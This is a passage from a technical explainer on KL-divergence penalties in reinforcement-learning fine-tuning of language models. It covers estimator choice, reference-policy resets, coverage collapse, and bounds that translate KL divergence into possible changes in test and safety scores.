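This is the forward divergence, which becomes infinite if the model drops a method completely. In theory, k3 in the loss should therefore protect rare methods better than the intended penalty, and in this example it pulls almost four times as hard. But that pull applies only when the model samples the rare method. If a method's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.001%, the model almost never samples it, so training goes a long time without correcting the drop. When the model does sample it, the ratio is 10,000 and the correction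 is enormous.

In this example, putting k3 in the reward pushes the policy the wrong way. The classical proof has become too rare, so it gets a penalty of 6.7, which lowers its reward and makes it rarer still. Adding the two parts of the gradient cancels their errors and gives 0.090 − 0.066 = 0.024.

In a response of many tokens, an early token changes the text that follows, and so changes the divergence at later tokens. A penalty calculated separately for each token in the loss omits this effect, even with k2, so Tang and Munos describe such losses as giving a partial gradient at best. With k3, each token's gradient follows the forward divergence, but the trained policy still generates the text before it, so the total gradient doesn't follow the forward divergence of whole responses.

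### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition maths, with beta between 0.05 and 1. The results match the gradients above quite closely:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, with the best test scores | Unstable at some values of beta |
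| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every beta | Stable, with lower test scores |

With beta at 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. The Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher, respectively. These results suggest that fixing the gradient can help both on and outside the training task. They are relative differences between two penalised models, so they don't show how much either one lost from its starting point.

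The choice between the correct gradient and k3 in the loss matters less when the model stays close to the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with beta at 0.001 and found that the two gave similar rewards at any given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, which required the smaller model to change much more. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, whereas k3 in the loss barely reduced it. They suspected that the difference would also appear in long reinforcement-learning runs but didn't test this.

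When a team makes several updates with the same responses, none of the simple versions of the KL penalty gives an unbiased gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects k3 by multiplying it by the token ratio used in clipping. Differentiating the product gives both parts of the token's gradient. The paper reports that ordinary k3 gave very large weights to tokens that had become much rarer than in the reference policy, which made updates noisy and training unstable.

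Other researchers reach a similar result in different ways. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a ratio that equals 1 but still has a gradient, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for whole responses because the ratio in k3 grows exponentially with the difference in log-probability.

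The penalty can also stabilize training on old responses. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown in an asynchronous system, where generation and training run in parallel and the responses lag several updates behind. Training was unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with beta at 0.005, whether the penalty was k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

For a new run, k1 in the reward is a sensible default. If the training program supports only a penalty in the loss, k2 is the simplest correct choice for single tokens sampled from the current policy, and the corrected k3 suits repeated updates on one batch. A team should check the code, because any of these versions may appear in a configuration file as "KL penalty".

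### Why beta values are hard to compare

The same beta can have very different effects depending on the estimator. On the problem that the reference policy solves in 25% of attempts, the optimal policy at a beta of 0.1 succeeds in 99.99% of attempts under the intended penalty, but in only 92.7% under the forward divergence, which k3 follows when used in the loss. Both figures come from treating each whole response as a single choice.

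GRPO also changes the penalty's effective strength, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not rescale a penalty in the loss. With rewards of 0 or 1, if 8 of 16 responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the weight of the reward and effectively halves beta. If only 1 of 16 is correct, the effective beta is about a quarter of its nominal value. If all 16 get the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the penalty affects the update.

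Copying a beta from another team's report makes sense only if the estimator, its placement and the reward scaling are also the same. Otherwise, it is better to run short trials with several values and compare how well the model keeps its existing capabilities at equal gains on the new task. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, lower values gave better maths scores, so a strong penalty could seem to preserve capabilities only because the model had learned less.

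### Training without a reference

*DAPO* removed the penalty when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to write long chains of reasoning. The paper argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Its step-by-step comparison of the method's other changes shows AIME accuracy rising from 30% to 50%, but doesn't separately measure the effect of removing the penalty.

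*Olmo 3* (2025) also omits the penalty, citing common practice and naming GLM-4.5 as another model trained this way. The aim was to allow less restricted updates, and the paper reports that removing the penalty did not destabilise training or lead the model to over-optimise its reward. These findings give good reason to expect a run to succeed on its own task, but they provide little evidence about whether the model kept unrelated skills.

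*DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the strength of the penalty by type of task and reports that a weak penalty, or none, could improve results in maths. This fits the idea that the penalty hinders learning most where the model has the most to learn, and it suggests that a team need not use the same beta for maths, chat and safety prompts.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, disputes the case for dropping the penalty altogether. It argues that this case often applies to base models that have had no SFT, whereas NVIDIA started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write coherent reasoning. NVIDIA found that a small penalty, with beta at 0.0001, kept training stable and the model's responses varied.

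### Replacing the reference during the run

Even a small penalty can eventually hold a model back. The NVIDIA team saw the penalty take up a growing share of the loss as training went on, which shrank the useful updates. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they did a hard reset, copying a recent version of the policy into the reference and clearing the optimiser's stored state.

The first of their eight training stages ended with unstable training and falling scores. After a hard reset, they resumed with otherwise the same settings and scores began to improve again, but clearing the optimiser may have helped as much as changing the reference. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as more responses per prompt. The team also mostly monitored the kinds of task it was training on, so the recovery isn't evidence that the model kept unrelated skills.

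In theory, resetting the reference is closely related to lowering beta. If training reaches the optimum after each reset, then after $t$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{tR(x,y)/\beta},$$

exactly the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/t$. Ten rounds with beta at 1 would lead to the same policy as one round with beta at 0.1, but in smaller steps.

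*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether the smaller steps matter. One RLHF experiment kept the original reference and divided beta by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. This worked better than a constant beta but not as well as resetting the reference, although reducing beta and resetting had the same theoretical target. The researchers think resets worked better because they kept the policy close to responses that the reward model could still judge accurately. That explanation may not apply to RLVR, which doesn't use a reward model.

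A reference can also change much more often. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small transformers to reverse sequences of tokens, rewarding them only when the whole answer was right. In the GRPO runs, penalising distance from the sampling policy (beta = 0.04) lowered the error rate from 66.6% to 14.5% for sequences of seven tokens, and from above 95% to 50.4% for sequences of ten. A moving reference can therefore stabilise learning even though it doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

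Resetting the reference at every update would leave the penalty with no effect, because the policy and the reference are identical immediately after a reset, which makes the penalty and its gradient zero. The penalty can only affect training if the team makes several updates between resets.

The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models use a moving reference in another way, according to Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. Instead of adding a separate penalty, their training minimises

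$$\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\big(R(x,y)-\bar R(x)\big)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\bar R$ the average reward for the prompt. With beta at 1, a response that beats the average by 0.75 should become $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1, times as likely. The target is a limited change from the current policy, and $\pi_t$ then moves forward for the next round.

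| Training report | Reference policy | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | None | 0 |
| *Olmo 3* | None | 0 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Used with a corrected k3 | Varies by domain; low or 0 can work best in maths |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Replaced when scores fall or level off | 0.0001 |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2, as described by Huang and colleagues | Replaced every round | Part of the squared loss |

Huang and colleagues also list the training procedures for DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1, and the ProRL method, among those that periodically reset the reference. ProRL's developers gave the same reason as the NVIDIA report, that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss.

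### How the best response can disappear

Huang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can make the best response exponentially rare while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. A small example shows how it starts. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt and a separate parameter for each:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Probability after one update |
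|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10% | 9.7% |
| B | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% |
| C | 0 | 20% | 16.2% |
| Average reward | | 0.730 | 0.763 |

The gradient for each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. B has a slightly lower reward than A but is seven times as common, so its gradient is larger (0.119, compared with 0.027). Probabilities have to add up to 1, so A becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward. Once B dominates, A can recover only slowly, because its gradient shrinks along with its probability.

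The fall is small in this example, but the theorem shows that it can be extreme. For any reward gap $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, there is a problem where the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, but REINFORCE takes exponentially long to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward and stay there. During training, the probability of the best response falls to roughly $e^{-c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ for some constant $c$. By contrast, 16 samples from the starting model would include a best response about 95% of the time.

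A penalty for diverging from the starting model doesn't prevent this. To let the policy get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, beta has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak has a strong effect only after the best response has become exponentially rare. A stronger penalty would act sooner, but it would stop the policy from getting that close to the best reward.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

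- There is only one prompt, and each response has its own parameter.
- The algorithm is plain REINFORCE with a constant learning rate of at most 1/5.
- The algorithm uses exact gradients, with no sampling noise.
- The reference is always the starting model, if there is a reference at all.

The separate parameters rule out interference between skills as the cause of the collapse, and the exact gradients rule out bad luck in sampling. But Huang and colleagues constructed the problem to produce the collapse, so the theorem shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

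The collapse also can't happen in this setting if the reward is simply right or wrong. With one prompt and rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The collapse requires partial credit, which NVIDIA's run gave by scoring code on the share of tests passed. Even with right-or-wrong rewards, one correct method can disappear as another replaces it, and training on many prompts can raise average accuracy while making the model worse at some problems.

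### What resets can guarantee

Huang and colleagues also proved that resets avoid coverage collapse in their model. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the average reward and the probability of the best response both rise every round. The penalty can be strong because each round only has to improve modestly on the last.

The analysis allows for some error, since real training is inexact. Suppose the starting model gives a best response one time in six, beta is 1 and there are 100 rounds. The final reward is then within 0.025 of the best possible if each round ends close enough to its own optimum. For at least 79% of prompts, the probability of a best response never falls below half of its starting value.

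In this example, "close enough" means about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. A language model is unlikely to meet that standard after a few noisy gradient steps. Huang and colleagues note that one to four steps per round is common in practice, but their theory suggests solving each round more thoroughly.

They also proved that particular algorithms, including simplified versions of PPO and Kimi's method, can meet the requirement with a reasonable number of samples and updates. The proofs assume that training keeps the pretrained features fixed and adjusts only a linear layer on top of them, and that the reward is linear in the same features. They also treat each response as a single unit. Fine-tuning normally changes the whole network, so the results are more useful as a reason to try resets than as a safety margin for a real run.

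### What a reset gives up

With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps pulling the model towards its original behaviour on the training prompts. If the reference is reset during training, the penalty instead pulls the model towards its behaviour at the time of the reset. If the model has stopped using classical proofs by then, the penalty will discourage the model from using them again.

Small losses can also add up across resets without ever producing a large penalty. Suppose the model uses a classical proof in 10% of attempts, and that share falls by a tenth of its current value between each reset and the next. After eight rounds, the share is 4.3%. The divergence from the latest reference never exceeds 0.0006 nats, while the divergence from the starting model has reached 0.022. In theory, this wouldn't happen between equally rewarded responses, because every round preserves their proportions.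 In practice, sampling noise and unfinished optimisation can change those proportions, and after a reset the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards the earlier ones.

The coverage guarantee is also narrower than what most teams want to preserve. It applies only to the highest-reward responses to prompts like those in training, not to unrelated skills or refusals.

For a short run from a finished chat model, a fixed reference with a small beta is the more cautious choice. If progress stalls in a longer run and the penalty has become a large part of the loss, resetting the reference is worth trying. The new reference should be a checkpoint that has passed the tests of existing skills, which may not be the latest one, especially if falling scores prompted the reset. It also makes sense to keep the original model and continue logging the divergence from it after the reset.

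## Calculating how far the outputs can shift

A team can log KL divergence throughout a run, and short formulas convert a value such as 0.1 nats into the number of points a test score could have lost. Other formulas predict the divergence from beta and the starting success rate. Some of the formulas assume an ideal run that ends exactly at the best policy for the penalised objective. All of them apply only to prompts where the penalty acts or where someone measures the divergence.

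### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the formula given earlier for the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y)=\beta\ln Z+\beta\ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Substituting this into the penalised objective $J$ gives, for any policy $\pi$,

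$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this identity to treat penalised training as an attempt to match the distribution $\pi^*$.

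Now suppose that the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and that the reference policy succeeds with probability $p$. The optimal success rate $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so ideal training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $p=0.25$, the odds start at 1 to 3. A beta of 1 multiplies them by 2.72 and a beta of 0.1 by about 22,000, which produces the success rates of 48% and 99.99% given earlier.

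Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doubles the gap, which has the same effect as halving beta. If every possible response to a prompt earns the same reward, because the model either always solves it or never does, the optimum is the reference policy.

### Limits from beta and from the starting success rate

The reference policy pays no penalty, so its score on the penalised objective is just its average reward. Any policy that scores at least as well must satisfy

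$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]}{\beta}.$$

The divergence is at most the reward gain divided by beta, as long as training leaves the penalised objective no lower than where it started, even if it doesn't reach the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain can't exceed 1, so the divergence is at most $1/\beta$. At a beta of 0.001 this bound is 1,000 nats, which makes it useless, since a few nats are enough to change behaviour completely.

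The starting success rate gives a much better limit, but only at the optimum. A correct response becomes $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ times as likely, and $Z$ is larger than $p\,e^{1/\beta}$, so no response can become more than $1/p$ times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ \ln\frac1p$$

however small beta is. For $p=0.25$ the ceiling is 1.386 nats:

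| Beta | Final success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reward gain / beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 1.385 | 6.114 | 7.499 |
| 0.001 | almost 1 | 1.386 | 748.6 | 750.0 |

In each row, the last column is the sum of the two divergences. This is always true at the optimum and explains why the limit from beta is so loose when beta is small. Almost all of the 750 nats are forward divergence, which grows without limit as the wrong responses disappear, while reverse divergence barely changes once the model almost always succeeds. Similarly, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that a forward measure of language drift can be infinite at a reward optimum.

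When responses can earn partial credit, $p$ becomes the probability of a response with the highest possible reward. If a coding problem is scored by the share of tests passed, and the starting model passes all of them once in 1,000 attempts, the ceiling is 6.9 nats. The outputs can therefore shift most on hard prompts. For three prompts with starting success rates of 90%, 25% and 0.1%, the average ceiling is 2.8 nats, and the hardest prompt accounts for more than four-fifths of the total.

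### The least divergence that a gain requires

A policy can't improve without moving at all. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the minimum from the fact that sorting responses into right and wrong can only reduce the divergence between two policies. A policy that raises the success rate from $p$ to $q$ must have

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \ge\ q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

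Raising the success rate from 25% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.95 nats. The optimum $\pi^*$ has exactly the minimum divergence for the success rate it reaches, because it keeps the relative proportions among the correct responses and among the wrong ones.

Any divergence beyond the minimum comes from changes within those two groups. In the earlier geometry example with a 25% starting success rate, perfect accuracy required 1.4 nats, but a policy that used only classical proofs diverged by 3.0. The extra 1.6 nats came from a change of method that didn't improve accuracy. A team can do the same subtraction for a real run by measuring the success rate and the whole-response divergence on each prompt. A large surplus is a reason to check what else has changed, though some of the surplus may come from harmless rewording.

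The same algebra helps with choosing beta. Dymetman suggests picking a target success rate, which is easier to interpret, and calculating

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

For a target success rate of 90%, beta should be 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, 0.30 if it starts at 25% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. Some training recipes use values of 0.001 or below, which are hundreds of times smaller. With values that small, the optimal model would almost always solve any problem that the starting model solves even occasionally.

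A single beta also spends divergence on prompts where there is little left to gain. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, solved for the optimum when the objective is pass@k instead of single-attempt accuracy. The final success rate then satisfies

$$k(1-q)^{k-1}=\beta\,\ln\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

Setting $k=1$ gives back the rule about odds. For $k=4$ and a beta of 0.1, solving the equation for three prompts gives:

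| Starting success | Final success, pass@1 objective | KL | Final success, pass@4 objective | KL | Equivalent beta for pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 4.56 | 51% | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 99.99% | 1.385 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 90% | above 99.99% | 0.105 | 90.3% | 0.00006 | 28 |

The last column shows the beta that would produce the same policy under the ordinary objective, an equivalence that Matrenok and colleagues proved for right-or-wrong rewards. On the easy prompt, the pass@4 objective acts like an extremely strong penalty and barely changes the model. The drawback is lower accuracy on a single attempt.

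### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling changes a model's outputs without training by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. Many papers give its divergence from that policy as $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ and use this formula to compare it with reinforcement learning. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

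The gap matters for verifiable rewards because many responses tie at 0 or 1. If the model solves a problem in 25% of attempts, best-of-16 solves it 99% of the time. The formula gives 1.84 nats, but the true figure is 1.32 if ties are broken at random. At best-of-1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the true figure stays below 1.386. A comparison that uses the formula can therefore make best-of-n look much more disruptive than it is.

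With random tie-breaking, best-of-n keeps the proportions among correct responses, as the penalised optimum does. On this problem, best-of-16 produces exactly the same distribution as ideal training with a beta of about 0.18. Before training, a team can therefore apply best-of-16 to the starting model and read the selected responses to see what a penalised run would ideally produce on that prompt.

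### From nats to test scores

Suppose that a test gives each response a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The average score can't change by more than the total variation distance between the two policies, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

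The inequality holds for any two policies, regardless of how they were trained. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points, and 0.0002 nats limits it to 1 point. At 2 nats or more, the inequality gives no information.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum allows an exact answer to compare with Pinsker's. Every correct response becomes more likely and every wrong one less likely, so the total variation distance is simply $q-p$. The table shows the limit as beta approaches zero:

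| Starting success rate | KL ceiling, ln(1/p) | Largest change by Pinsker | Largest change, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.386 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 4.605 | 1 | 0.99 |

On difficult prompts, even perfect training can change the responses almost completely, because the model must respond differently to solve them. A large divergence on these prompts therefore isn't by itself a sign of damage.

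Pinsker's inequality limits the change in percentage points, so it is a weak safeguard for rare skills. Dropping a method that the model uses in 1% of attempts can produce a divergence of only 0.01 nats. At that divergence, the inequality allows any average score to move by up to 7 points, which is more than the method's 1% share, so it doesn't rule out losing the method completely. If only that method solves a certain problem, pass@100 on that problem falls from 63% to zero. A limit for pass@k has to use the total divergence of all k responses, which is k times the divergence of one response. Guaranteeing that pass@100 moves by no more than 10 points therefore requires a divergence of at most 0.0002 nats per response.

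The test must also use the same sampling settings as the divergence measurement, because at temperature zero even a tiny divergence can change an answer from always right to always wrong.

Reward is one of the scores that these inequalities cover. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, used a generalisation of Pinsker's inequality to explain an earlier experimental finding, that reward tends to grow with the square root of KL divergence. Learned reward models have no maximum score, so the ordinary inequality doesn't apply to them. Mroueh proved instead that

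$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R]\ \le\ \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

if very high and very low rewards are about as rare under the reference policy as in a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$. No training algorithm can beat this limit. It also concerns only the reward in use, and when that reward overestimates what people want, the true gain is smaller and can turn into a loss.

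### Predicting side effects from the starting model

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied how much RLVR can change a safety score, though their algebra works for any score between 0 and 1. Their worst-case limit is

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big|\le\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

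The chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to responses that have become many times more likely. In the example with $p=0.25$ and a beta of 1, the limit based on it is 0.52, which is weaker than Pinsker's 0.24. At a beta of 0.1, the limit is 1.73, which is uninformative because a score between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1.

The same proof gives a more useful bound, $\sigma_s\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which includes the score's standard deviation under the reference policy, $\sigma_s$, as an extra factor. If 1% of the starting model's responses show some bad behaviour, $\sigma_s$ is about 0.1, and at a beta of 1 the share can change by at most 5 percentage points, compared with 24 under Pinsker's inequality. Chi-squared is hard to measure for long responses, because a few enormous probability ratios can dominate the average.

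Cho and colleagues also give a limit based on covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. With $w=e^{R/\beta}$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}.$$

They state it as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof ends in an equality. At the optimum, the formula gives the change itself, so it offers no safety margin. It is more valuable as a forecast. For a right-or-wrong reward it reduces to

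$$(q-p)\times(\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{wrong}})$$

where the last two terms are the starting model's average scores on its correct and its wrong responses.

Suppose the starting model solves 25% of its attempts at a problem, and mixes languages in 12% of its correct responses and 4% of its wrong ones. Its overall rate of mixing is then 6%. If training raises accuracy to nearly 100%, the formula predicts a rise of 6 points, to 12%. A team can calculate this before training from responses it already has. If the trained model mixes languages in 30% of its responses, something in the run other than favouring correct answers caused the other 18 points.

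When the score is unrelated to success, the covariance is zero and the optimum leaves the average score unchanged. Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed verifiable reward can achieve this for safety. The assumption has to hold among the starting model's responses to each prompt, and it can fail for ordinary reasons, such as correct solutions being longer or more likely to contain code.

### Adding up many updates

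A run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, and a small divergence at each one doesn't guarantee a small total. Adding the individual KL divergences isn't a valid way to limit the total, because a chain of small divergences can connect two policies that are much further apart. Total variation distances do add up safely. *MMLA* (2026) therefore applies Pinsker's inequality to each update and sums the results:

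$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_K,\pi_0)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{i-1})}.$$

With 100 updates of 0.0002 nats each, every term is 0.01 and the sum is 1. Total variation can never exceed 1, so the result is uninformative.

The formula is not overly pessimistic, because 100 updates of about this size can raise the probability of an event from 8% to 92% if they all push in the same direction. The divergence from the starting model is then about 2.06 nats, roughly a hundred times the 0.02 nats found by adding up the divergences of the individual updates.

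The reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the weights. Zhu and colleagues use the standard approximation

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction of change. Doubling $\Delta$ quadruples the divergence, and 100 equal steps in one direction multiply it by 10,000. If the steps point in unrelated directions, much of the movement cancels and the divergence grows only about a hundredfold. Real training lies somewhere between the two. The approximation also fails once the policy has moved far.

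Clipping doesn't keep the outputs close to the starting model's. Even if it held every token's ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, the simplest limit in Zhu and colleagues' analysis would allow a divergence of 223 nats in a single update for a 1,000-token response. Their one-step theory gives a tighter limit for very small updates, but they still saw the divergence rise steadily in a run with no reference penalty. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) therefore states its robustness result in terms of how far the final policy has moved, not the clip range. Applying this to a real run means measuring each checkpoint directly against the starting model.

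Divergence also accumulates within a response, because the whole-response KL is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Many training programs log only the average per token. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, enough for Pinsker's inequality to allow a change of up to 71 percentage points. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to bound how much the text before a given token can differ between two policies. At 0.001 nats per token, the bound is 0.22 after 100 tokens and reaches 1 after 2,000.

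The ceiling of $\ln(1/p)$ also applies to the whole response. If a prompt has a 25% starting success rate and the logged shift is 0.01 nats per token over 1,000-token responses, the model has moved 10 nats, while the ideal policy would have moved less than 1.4.

### When training misses the optimum

A real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 possible sequences correct. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't reliably copy the first.

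It can, however, succeed by repeating one token. At a beta of 0.2, the trained model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At 0.1, it gave 97% to just one sequence. The ideal policy would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that the model had stopped producing. The model could have come much closer to the ideal policy, but only by producing more wrong answers, and when the penalty is weak, the closer match doesn't make up for the extra errors.

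In a simplified version where all 27 sequences start out equally likely, $p$ is one third and the ceiling is 1.1 nats. Putting all the probability on one sequence gives a KL divergence of ln 27, or 3.3 nats, which is three times the ceiling. The limit from beta still holds when training is imperfect, but at a beta of 0.1 it allows up to 6.7 nats, which is too loose to prevent this collapse.

Language models are far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction. But flexibility alone doesn't prevent collapse. Gradient ascent still led to collapse when beta was small, even in a version of the toy model that could represent the ideal policy.

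By the identity for $J$, a policy whose penalised score is $\epsilon$ below the maximum has a divergence of exactly $\epsilon/\beta$ from the ideal policy. With $\beta = 0.001$, a shortfall of 0.005, equivalent to half a percentage point of accuracy, corresponds to a divergence of 5 nats. Two runs with almost identical scores can therefore behave very differently. The formulas for the optimum assume that the program applies the intended reverse penalty, but it does not do so when k3 is used in the loss.

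For these reasons, $\ln(1/p)$ and the covariance formula work best as benchmarks for a real run. If the measured divergence is far above the ceiling, the run has changed the model more than the task required. Pinsker's inequality applies to any divergence the team measures, whether or not the run has reached the optimum.

### Prompts outside the training set

Beirami and colleagues write that a small divergence from the reference policy implies that the reference policy's capabilities are "largely preserved". Pinsker's inequality supports this claim on prompts where someone has measured the divergence, except for rare skills. The claim doesn't follow for other prompts, which usually cover most of what a team wants to preserve.

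The model's outputs on those other prompts depend on how updates made for the training task change the shared weights. The penalty never acts on these prompts, so treating them as having a constant reward of zero does not show that the optimum leaves their outputs unchanged.

Suppose that a weight change shifts the log-odds between two equally good maths methods by 0.1 and lowers the log-odds of refusing a harmful request by 2. On the maths prompt, the divergence is about 0.00125 nats, so no score there can move by more than 2.5 points. The refusal rate, however, falls from 95% to 72%, because the Fisher information in the direction of the weight change is small on the maths prompt and much larger on the harmful request. *MMLA* also warns that a bound calculated on one set of prompts does not cover unseen inputs, tool calls or other external effects.

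None of the inequalities here can exclude this case. A limit that covered other prompts would have to assume how changes on one prompt relate to changes on another, and nobody has a general rule for that in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues found a correlation between divergence on the new task and forgetting elsewhere, which is evidence that such cases aren't typical in the models they tested. But the correlation is empirical and could fail for a particular skill.

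Cho and colleagues trained on maths with a beta of 0.0001 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter one, so beta alone limited the divergence on maths prompts to 10,000 and 1,000 nats respectively. They then tested safety on harmful requests, where the penalty hadn't been applied. The formulas don't predict the results of those tests, so the results are only experimental evidence.

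A team can apply Pinsker's inequality to another skill by measuring the divergence on prompts that use it. For example, it can sample the trained model's responses to 500 French prompts and average the log-ratio of their probabilities under the trained and starting models. If the true average is 0.005 nats, the average of any 0-to-1 score on prompts of that kind can have changed by at most 0.05. The same average could also come from a divergence of 0.5 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest. The average score on that 1% could then change by up to 0.5, so the team should also look at the prompts with the largest log-ratios.

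## Checking for problems the model could once solve

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at part of the task it is learning, even while its average accuracy rises. To find these losses, a team needs many attempts per problem or a record of the model's results on each problem during the run.

### Starting models catch up over many attempts

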